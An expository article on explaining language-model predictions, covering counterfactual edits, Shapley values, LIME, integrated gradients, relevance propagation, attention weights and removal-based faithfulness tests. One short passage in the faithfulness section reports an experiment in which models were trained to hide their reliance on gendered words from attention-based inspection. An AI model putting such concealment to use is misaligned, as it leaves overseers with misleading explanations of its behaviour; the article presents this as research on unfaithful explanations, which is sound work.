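# Explaining the results of language models: single predictions, domains and whole models

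## What there is to explain in a language model's result

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Some sort texts, for instance into favourable and unfavourable film reviews, and others write them. In both cases the user receives a result without an explanation of what produced it. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to provide explanations that the people who need them can understand.

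Language software used to consist largely of rules, decision trees and logistic regressions, which a person can inspect (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*). The deep neural networks that followed gave better results but were much harder to inspect. Research on this problem has since grown into a large field. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, sifted more than 14,000 papers and kept about 2,000 that deal with interpreting models of language.

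### From text to score

A model works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to every token's vector. The first comes from attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. For token $i$ the model computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for each token $j$ that it may draw on. The weights sum to 1, and the model adds

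$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W$$

to the vector of token $i$, where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and $W$ is a matrix learned in training. A layer does this several times in parallel, with different weights and matrices, and each of these units is an attention head. The second addition comes from a small network that transforms each vector separately. The numbers that arise inside the model while it processes a particular text are its activations. They change with every input, whereas parameters such as $W$ stay fixed once training ends.

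After the last layer, another matrix turns a vector into one score for each possible result. These scores are the logits, $z$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a film-review classifier gives "positive" a logit of 2.3 and "negative" a logit of 0, the probability of "positive" is $e^{2.3}/(e^{2.3}+e^{0})$, or about 0.91. Logits of 5.3 and 3 would give the same probability, since it depends only on the difference between them. Explaining the label therefore means explaining why one logit was higher than the other.

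An explanation can also describe how a score responds to its inputs. The gradient of a score with respect to a token's vector is the rate at which the score would change if that vector shifted slightly in each direction. Many explanation methods use it as a measure of sensitivity that takes little compute. The gradient describes very small shifts, though, and replacing one word with another can shift the vector a lot.

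A classifier runs this computation once per text and picks the label with the highest score. A model that generates text runs it again for every token. The possible results are then all the tokens in its vocabulary. The model picks one according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts over, so that the probability of a whole sequence is a product:

$$\Pr(\text{sequence})=\prod_{k=1}^{m}\Pr(w_k\mid w_{<k})$$

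Here $m$ is the number of tokens, $w_k$ is the token in place $k$, and $w_{<k}$ is all the tokens before it. An answer of 200 tokens comes from 200 predictions, each of which depends on the ones before it, so the question "why did the model give this answer?" is not about any single score. The two uses overlap, because almost any language task can be turned into a task of predicting words (Vassar College teaching slides, 2025). For example, a text generator can act as a sentiment classifier if one compares the scores it gives to "positive" and "negative" as the next word after a review.

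Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture built around attention, which come in three families. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, turn a text into vectors that work well for classification. Decoder-only models, such as the GPT series, predict each token from the ones before it. Encoder-decoder models, such as BART, encode one text and generate another from it, as in translation. The family matters when reading the evidence because it limits which explanations are possible and because research has moved from one family to another. Ferrando and colleagues note that earlier surveys dealt mainly with encoders like BERT. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT and its successors are decoders.

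### One review, many reviews, the whole model

In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) trained a sentiment classifier on IMDb film reviews. It used RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, and labelled 95.9% of test reviews correctly. One review praises the "outstanding acting abilities" of the cast, calls the film fun and ends with "7/10". The classifier labelled it positive. The researchers then ran a program that searches for small edits that change a label. The edit it found for this review changed only the rating, from "7/10" to "4/10", and the classifier labelled the edited review negative.

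The edited review is a counterfactual, a version of the input with something changed to see whether the output changes. It supports a prediction-level explanation, an account of why a model gave one particular output for one particular input. Here, the explanation is that the label depended on the rating. The praise may well still have pushed the score towards "positive", but with less effect than the "4". Whether the classifier's behaviour is a fault depends on the task. If the task is to infer an opinion from prose, a rating in the text reveals the answer, and researchers call such a pattern a shortcut.

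Finding out whether the classifier treats other reviews in the same way requires a domain-level explanation, a general statement about what a model relies on across texts of one kind. Ross and colleagues took 902 reviews for which a very small edit had been enough to change the prediction, and counted which tokens the edits removed or inserted more often than expected from their ordinary frequency. Edits towards "negative" tended to remove "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" and to insert "1", "4" and words like "awful".

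Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, measured the same reliance on ratings in a different classifier, built on BERT. In 100 reviews that all contained a rating, deleting the rating changed 9% of the labels. Inverting it (a 1 became a 9) changed 34%, and replacing it with the opposite extreme changed 38%. So the classifier did use ratings, but the single review above would have been a poor guide to the rest, since 62% of the labels did not change even with the opposite extreme. The figures also depend heavily on the edit. Someone who only deleted ratings would have concluded that they hardly matter. And because all 100 reviews had a rating, the experiment doesn't show what the classifier relies on when there is none.

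A model-level explanation describes what a model represents or computes across inputs. For the film-review classifier, it might identify a direction in the activations that tracks how favourable a text is, or the attention heads that carry the digit in "7/10" to where the model computes the label. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, distinguish the information a model encodes from the information it uses. They cite experiments in which language models encoded the tense and grammatical number of words even though neither was relevant to the label. Finding a direction that tracks favourability would therefore not show that it influences the classifier's label.

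Surveys of the field divide these scopes differently. Danilevsky and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which explain how the model makes predictions regardless of the input. Of the 50 papers they reviewed, 46 were local, partly because they had searched for papers that justify predictions. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, add class explanations, which summarise the model with regard to one label, such as the concepts that lead to "positive". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, describe a middle scope, which covers a group of predictions such as all the false positives of a class. Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*, also use this middle scope and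 extend it to clusters of examples that share some feature.

A "global" explanation can describe either a model's behaviour on a body of text or its internal workings. Calderon and Reichart use the term in the first sense, for a description that holds for the entire data distribution. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $f$ be the model and $X_{\text{rel}}$ the region of inputs on which people mean to use it. A simpler model $T$ is a global explanation of $f$ if it has low complexity and approximates $f$ well on $X_{\text{rel}}$. It is a local explanation if it has low complexity but approximates $f$ well only on a ball around one input, $B_r(x^*)=\{x : d(x,x^*)\le r\}$, for some distance $d$. If $X_{\text{rel}}$ consists of film reviews, a global explanation in this sense is very nearly a domain-level explanation, and it involves nothing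 inside the network. Atakishiyev and colleagues instead divide the subject into local explainability and mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which leaves no separate category for domain-level explanations. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes local explanations, global analyses of behaviour and stored knowledge, and mechanistic work.

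There is a good reason to keep the middle level. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, give the example of a model that follows one of two rules, depending on the sign of a sixth variable:

$$f(X) = (a_1X_1 + a_2X_2)\,\mathbb{1}_{X_6<0} + (a_3X_3 + a_4X_4)\,\mathbb{1}_{X_6>0}$$

In any single case, only two of the first four variables matter, but an average over all cases gives some importance to all four. The proposed remedy is to group cases in which the same variables matter and explain each group separately. The work is on machine learning in general, not text, but a film-review classifier could behave the same way, using the rating when a review has one and the adjectives when it doesn't. An average over all reviews would then give some importance to both and describe neither group accurately.

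The level of explanation people need depends on what they have to decide. According to Calderon and Reichart, a physician wants the reasons for the prediction about a particular patient, and a customer wants the reasons for a decision that affects them, while scientists and business managers mostly want the general pattern. Researchers can sometimes combine local results into a general one. For example, they can change the same concept in every text of a collection, record the effect each time, and average the effects with suitable adjustments to get an estimate for the whole collection.

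### Explaining afterwards, or building the explanation in

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model, such as the edits to the film review. An explanation can also come from the model's own structure, and researchers call this kind intrinsic, self-explaining or built-in. A small decision tree is a simple example. A more complex one is the concept bottleneck model, in which a neural network first extracts features that people can understand and a transparent formula then combines them. For film reviews, the features might be scores for acting, plot and pace, with a weighted sum producing the label. Such a model is only partly transparent, because the network that produces the scores is still opaque.

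Built-in explanation is attractive when the stakes are high because the explanation shown to the user is part of the model's actual computation. Madsen and colleagues say it is uncommon in industry because the design work usually has to be redone for each task. A post hoc method works on existing models, cannot lower their accuracy, and can still be used when a court asks about a decision made last year. Critics answer that post hoc methods often give false explanations, and that it may be unreasonable to expect an explanation from a model that wasn't designed to provide one. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that most techniques in use for these models are post hoc, so the argument has limited practical bearing on them at present.

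The boundary between intrinsic, or self-explaining, methods and post hoc ones is also less firm than it sounds. Danilevsky and colleagues count attention weights as self-explaining because the model computes them while making its prediction, but Calderon and Reichart list them among post hoc methods. Calderon and Reichart also count as intrinsic any justification that a model writes for its own answer, although a justification written after the answer cannot have contributed to it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) sensibly conclude that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" needs checking. They give the example of attention, which researchers took to be inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on this.

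### Plausible and false

Checking an explanation has to establish its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what produced the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people, and complain that many papers conflate the two.

The film review shows that an explanation can be plausible but false. Suppose a tool highlights "outstanding", "impressed" and "fun" as the words that determined the label. Most readers would accept this, because a person would have pointed to the same words. But all three also appear in the edited review, which the classifier labelled negative. Highlighting only "7/10" would be closer to the truth, even though it would make the tool look broken.

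Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show the difference between a faithful explanation and a convincing one. A printout of all the model's parameters would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. One could also ask the audience which words *they* would go by and present their answer as the explanation, which would be entirely convincing but have nothing to do with the model. Because a faithful explanation need not be convincing, an odd-looking one is hard to interpret. If the highlights fall on "the" and "a" instead of "awesome", either the classifier has picked up a strange pattern in its training data or the explanation is wrong, and one can't tell which from the highlights alone.

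An explanation is dangerous when it is highly plausible but not very faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons that the judge takes to be the model's own. The mismatch can also be deliberate. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to place very little attention on words such as "he" and "she" while still using those words to make predictions. Anyone who inspected the attention weights would have concluded that gender played no part.

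An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight was false. Human approval does not show that an explanation is faithful either, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

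Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition, and in practice researchers define it by whichever test they run. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will be strictly faithful, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose information and so will be wrong for some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough when a model classifies the sentiment of film reviews but not when it answers questions, or reliable for some kinds of input but not others.

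## Scoring the words of an input

Most explanations of single predictions highlight words in the input. The highlights come from an attribution, a set of scores for how much each input unit, usually a token or a word, contributed to the output. A positive score means the unit raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered it.

Many methods compute these scores by comparing the full text with versions that lack some of its words. They need a value function, which is the number the model returns when it receives only a chosen subset of the units. For a film-review classifier, this could be the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". Suppose that such a classifier has the following value function $f$ for the phrase "not bad":

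| Words kept | $f$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

Each word looks unfavourable alone, but together they are mildly favourable. The total is −1 − 2 + 4 = 1, the sum of the two separate effects and a bonus of 4 that appears only when both words are present. On this phrase, the methods below differ only in how they assign the bonus.

### Deleting one word at a time

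The simplest method deletes each word in turn, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. Researchers call this leave-one-out:

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without unit $i$. The score of "not" is $f(\text{not bad}) - f(\text{bad}) = 1 - (-2) = 3$, and the score of "bad" is $1 - (-1) = 2$. The method needs one run for the full text and one for each word, so a review of 179 tokens, about the average for IMDb, takes 180 runs.

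*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses deletion scores as the reference for judging faster methods, because these scores depend only on the model's outputs and not on how its computation is programmed.

The two scores add up to 5, although the whole phrase scores only 1. Deleting either word breaks up the combination, so each word gets the full bonus of 4. Redundant words have the opposite problem. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful" and either alone would produce the same score, deleting just one changes nothing, so both receive 0.

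### Sharing out the score

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among players who contribute in different combinations. For a text, the players are the words. The method adds them to an empty text one at a time, each in its original position, and credits each word with the change in score it causes. If "not" comes first, it takes the score from 0 to −1, and "bad" then takes it from −1 to +1, a change of +2. If "bad" comes first, it gets −2 and "not" gets +3. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. For "not" it is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, and for "bad" it is (2 − 2)/2 = 0.

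For a text whose words form a set $N$ of size $n$, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the model's score when word $i$ is added to the words in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. The sum covers every subset of the other words, so computing it exactly requires the model's score for all $2^n$ subsets of the text's $n$ words. Two words have 4 subsets, 20 words have about a million, and a review of 179 tokens has more than $10^{53}$. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

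*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made Shapley values popular in machine learning under the name SHAP. The paper considers explanations that score each unit and add up the scores, and proves that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores plus the value for an empty input must equal the model's output. Units absent from the input must score 0. If a model changes so that a unit contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other units, that unit's score must not fall. The theorem takes the value function as given, but for text that function depends on how words are removed.

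The deletion scores (3 and 2) and the Shapley values (1 and 0) are both correct, because they measure different things. A deletion score is the change in the rating when one word is removed and the rest stay. A Shapley value is a word's share of the difference between the ratings of the full text and an empty one. An editor who wants to know which word the rating depends on needs the deletion scores, while someone who wants scores that add up to the total needs the Shapley values. The Shapley value of 0 for "bad" is the average of −2 and +2, so it doesn't mean that the word is irrelevant, and deleting it would still lower the rating by 2. A single number per word can't show that the meaning comes from the combination, which is why some methods score pairs and groups of words.

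### Fitting a simple model around one text

LIME explains a prediction with a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one closely enough near a particular input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text. The program makes many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the model on each copy. It then represents each copy as a list of ones and zeros for words present and absent, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a linear formula $g$ that predicts the model's scores from the list. The fit minimises

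$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $z$ is a copy, $D$ is its distance from the original $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. A limit on the number of words in the formula keeps it readable. The output is the list of coefficients, one for each word in the formula.

"Not bad" has only four versions, so one can do the fit by hand. With equal weights, the best formula is −1 + 1 for "not" + 0 for "bad". Its coefficients equal the Shapley values, but its predictions are wrong by 1 on all four versions. For the full phrase, it predicts 0 where the model returned +1, because a sum of separate word effects cannot express the bonus. With weights of 1 for the full phrase, 1/2 for each single word and 1/3 for the empty text, the coefficients become 1.5 and 0.5. As the weight of the empty text shrinks towards zero,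 they approach the deletion scores, 3 and 2. The result therefore depends on $\sigma$, a setting of the explanation tool, even though the classifier stays the same.

Lundberg and Lee noticed this connection and worked out which weights make the fit return Shapley values for a text of any length. A copy that keeps $k$ of the $n$ words gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full text, so the formula must be exact on both. This method is called Kernel SHAP. It needs fewer runs of the model than averaging over sampled orders does for similar accuracy.

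Such scores can reveal that a classifier has learned a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy did not reveal this shortcut because the unseen posts had the same headers.

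Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same text can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that this sampling and other parts of the fitting process introduce uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Gradients

Deletion, LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who also has access to its internals can get a score for every token much faster, from one run forwards and one backwards. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient of the score with respect to a token's vector by the vector itself and adds up the products:

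$$R_t = \nabla_{x_t} f \cdot x_t$$

The idea comes from linear models, where coefficient times value is exactly what a variable contributes.

Applying this to "not bad" requires scores for words that are only partly present. Let $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for "not" and "bad", and suppose the network computes $F(a,b) = -a - 2b + 4ab$, which matches the table when $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. The slope for "not" is $-1 + 4b$ and the slope for "bad" is $-2 + 4a$. With both words present, the slopes are 3 and 2, the same as the deletion scores. They match because $F$ is linear in each variable separately, which a real network is not.

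When a function is not linear, its gradient can give no credit to an input that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the slope is 0, so the input gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 if the input were 0. Similarly, if a review contained so much praise that its score had levelled off, no word of praise would get credit.

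Gradient times input does poorly on language models. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested it on sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The correct form depends on the verb's subject, so a method succeeded if the subject was among the two tokens with the highest scores. For Llama-3.2-1B, gradient times input succeeded in 37% of cases and random scores in 24%. For the small version of GPT-2, it did slightly worse than random scores, at 26% against 28%.

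Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input meant to carry no information, and the program adds up the gradients at points on the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is one number in a token's vector, and summing over the vector gives the token's score. The method includes slopes along the line that have fallen to zero at the input. For "not bad" with an empty baseline, $a$ and $b$ increase together, so $a = b = \alpha$. The score of "not" is the integral of $-1 + 4\alpha$ from 0 to 1, which is 1, and the score of "bad" is the integral of $-2 + 4\alpha$ over the same range, which is 0.

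These scores are the Shapley values again, and they sum to the difference between the model's output for the full phrase and its output for an empty one. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, meaning that the scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and completeness gives a way to check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

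The two methods can also disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective", though they argued from a list of axioms that integrated gradients was the natural choice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the claims of uniqueness. They prove uniqueness under four revised sets of axioms, but only within a restricted class of methods.

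### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, with redistribution rules of its own. It starts with the logit as the total relevance and divides it among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the tokens. In a layer that computes weighted sums $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it put in:

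$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The rule conserves relevance, meaning the total stays the same from layer to layer.

Transformers contain operations that this rule doesn't cover. Attention multiplies two computed quantities, a weight and a vector, and the weight itself comes out of a softmax. An earlier adaptation, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all relevance through the vectors. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, split the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For the softmax, with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, they derive

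$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Bigl(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i\sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Bigr)$$

This step does not pass all the relevance to the inputs. A softmax with $N$ inputs outputs $1/N$ for each input even when all of them are zero, so part of its output does not come from any input, and the rule leaves that part unassigned. Normalisation layers, which rescale a vector, pass relevance through unchanged.

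Suppose that a network computes $-a - 2b + 4ab$ for "not bad", where $a = 1$ represents "not" and $b = 1$ represents "bad". The terms are −1 for "not", −2 for "bad" and 4 for the two words together. AttnLRP splits the 4 equally, so "not" scores 1 and "bad" scores 0. If "not" acts through the attention weight and "bad" through the value vector, CP-LRP gives the whole 4 to "bad", and the scores are −1 and 2. Both pairs add up to the output of 1, so conservation alone can't show which rule is better.

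AttnLRP is attractive because it takes about as much computation as one backward run, whatever the length of the text. Achtibat and colleagues left Kernel SHAP out of their tests on large language models because it required too much computation. They compared the methods by replacing tokens in order of their scores, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and measuring the gap between the two curves. With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on IMDb reviews, AttnLRP scored 2.50, integrated gradients 1.23 and gradient times input 0.12, while random scores gave about 0. The ranking was the same for predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles.

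In the verb test by Arras and colleagues, AttnLRP ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 88% of cases for Llama-3.2-1B. For small GPT-2 the figure was 71%, lower than for the older LRP variant (74%) and ALTI-Logit (87%). Arras and colleagues do not know why the ranking of methods changes between model families, so a method's good result on one model is weak evidence that it will work well on another.

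You et al. found a more basic flaw, which is that equal splitting can give different scores for the same function. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4 has an output of 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, equal splitting gives scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Each deletion score is 24 in both cases. Integrated gradients also avoids this problem, since gradients don't depend on how the network arranges the computation.

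They also compared each method with deletion scores for a BERT classifier. On short film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. The "not bad" example is a reason for some caution about counting the last figure against integrated gradients. Integrated gradients divides a total among the words, as Shapley values do, and a method can do that correctly and still disagree with deletion.

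Work on the propagation rules continues. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored how the model encodes each token's position, and so lost relevance during propagation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to elementary operations so that they carry over between architectures. The older methods also remain in use. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares its method with integrated gradients, gradient times input and AttnLRP, though for scoring components inside the model, not words.

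### Attention weights as an explanation

Researchers often presented attention weights as ready-made attributions until Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*. They used recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads a text word by word, with one attention layer on top that takes a weighted average of the vectors for all positions.

They first compared attention weights with gradient and deletion scores, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation with attention was about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for deletion on IMDb reviews, and below 0.15 for both on newsgroup posts. Gradient and deletion scores agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention.

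They then kept the trained model fixed and changed only its attention weights. For a review containing "what a waste of time", the model put much of its attention on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They searched for and found a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that also gave 0.01. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that heatmaps of the two sets of weights can't both show which words were responsible for the prediction, so neither is trustworthy.

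Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first experiment but objected to the second. The search had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and found new weights for each review separately. With 179 weights to adjust and only one output to match, its success was not surprising. They also argued that attention might provide one explanation, even if others are possible.

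They ran four tests of their own. First they froze the attention weights so that every word counted equally. On news articles the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needed the attention weights there, so shuffling them proves nothing. On clinical notes about diabetes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Next they retrained the same model from eight random starting points. The attention weights were much the same each time for film-review sentences, but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, even though nobody was trying to change them.

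In the third test, a simpler network that processes each word in isolation used the original model's attention weights. It scored 0.905 on IMDb with these weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights, so the original weights carry information about which words matter. The final test successfully trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. However, their weights differed less from the originals than those found in Jain and Wallace's search, and most worked poorly in the simple network (0.700 on IMDb). The exception was a set of notes on anaemia, where the altered weights did as well as the originals.

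The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Attention weights are not arbitrary, but reading them as deletion scores will often be wrong. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) offers a likely reason. It found that attention tracks the importance of a network's intermediate vectors better than that of the input words. By the time the attention layer acts, the vector at "bad" already contains information about "not". *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) narrowed the other finding, because it could not produce alternative weights when it extended the search to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

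Raw attention weights are even harder to interpret in transformers, because every attention head in every layer has its own. Attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers to trace each token's influence back to the input. In tests by Achtibat and colleagues with Llama 2, it did worse than random scores on both text tasks. It also gives the same heatmap whichever label is being explained. A more promising approach is to learn how much each head's weights should count. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) does this by fitting a combination of the weights to the measured effects of removing parts of the input, and it matches methods that need far more computation.

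### What takes the place of a missing word

All the figures for "not bad" come from the table of values, and filling in that table requires a way to give the model only part of the phrase. A word can be removed by deleting it and closing the gap, replacing it with a mask token, setting its vector to zeros, blocking attention to it, or substituting other words and averaging the results. Each method defines a different value function, so each may give a different attribution. The choice can matter a lot. For the classifier that relied on ratings in film reviews, deleting a rating changed far fewer labels than replacing it did.

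Most of these choices produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a review with random words missing. If the score drops, the missing word may have mattered, or the broken text itself may have caused the drop, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out for altered images. The problem is mildest for deletion scores, which need texts with only one word missing. LIME and Shapley values also use texts with most of the words missing.

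Integrated gradients has the same problem. Its usual baseline for text is a vector of zeros for every token, which doesn't correspond to any real text, and the points between it and the real input are mixtures that no sentence could produce. Sundararajan and colleagues defend zeros by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, and they advise checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. Arras and colleagues object that the choice of baseline can change the explanation a great deal, and that a user who doesn't already know the right answer has no way to choose a baseline.

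Lundberg and Lee define the value of a partial input as the model's average output over likely completions, which keeps the text natural. That average is hard to compute, so their practical methods usually fill each gap independently of the remaining words, which makes the text unnatural again.

Natural completions also change the meaning of the scores, which then partly reflect what people tend to write. Suppose words like "good" or "worth" usually follow "not", so the average score for "not" plus a likely next word is −2 instead of the −1 in the table. The Shapley values then become 0.5 for each word. "Bad" goes from no credit to half the credit, although the classifier still gives "not bad" the same score.

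The same uncertainty affects many checks of the scores, because they also remove words and watch the output. You and colleagues acknowledge that it may affect their reference scores, which they obtained by masking tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because no experiment they could think of let them tell whether an odd result came from the altered data, a badly behaved model or a bad explanation method.

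## Testing whether word scores are faithful

Most tests of word scores remove words and watch the prediction. If the highlighted words really produced the label, the model should become less confident without them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures that researchers still use widely. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words:

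$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the highlighted words are removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highlighted words are left. Despite the name, a low score is good, because those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

The classifier that rated "not bad" at +1, "not" at −1 and "bad" at −2 gives these texts probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12 of being positive. If an explanation highlights "not", its comprehensiveness is 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.61 and its sufficiency is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. If it highlights "bad", its comprehensiveness is 0.46 and its sufficiency is 0.61, so "not" is the better highlight on both measures. But 0.46 is a poor sufficiency score, since the classifier labels "not" alone as negative. The score falls to 0 only if the explanation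 highlights both words.

The measures can also contradict each other. Suppose a review contains "awful" and "dreadful", and either word alone is enough for the model to confidently predict "negative". Highlighting only "awful" then gives a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is what a word that doesn't matter would get.

Both measures need a decision about how many words to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results. They also measured how well the scores matched passages that people had marked as evidence. For a BERT-based classifier of film reviews, they found:

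| Scores from | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Match with human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random numbers | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME did best on both removal tests, while attention came closest to the human highlights. So by these measures, the most plausible scores were not the most faithful. The random row provides a baseline for the others, because removing half of a review will often affect a classifier's prediction, whichever half is removed.

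Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even when the measures have the same names. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) follows the original definitions for large language models but removes between 10% and 50% of the tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts how often the label changes and ignores smaller shifts in probability. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the tests to generated text and reverses the original scale, so that high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good.

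### What the removal tests take for granted

Removal tests share a weakness with many of the scores they check, since the gaps left in a text may themselves confuse the model. Lyu and colleagues consider this more serious for language than for images, because deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, while deleting a pixel barely changes an image. The effect is large even for images. They describe an experiment in which Hooker and colleagues removed the supposedly important pixels from both the training and test images, then retrained the classifier. It stayed reasonably accurate with 90% of the pixels gone. Much of the drop in accuracy in tests without retraining may therefore occur because the altered input is unfamiliar to the model. Retraining doesn't really solve the problem, though, because it produces a different model from the one that needed explaining.

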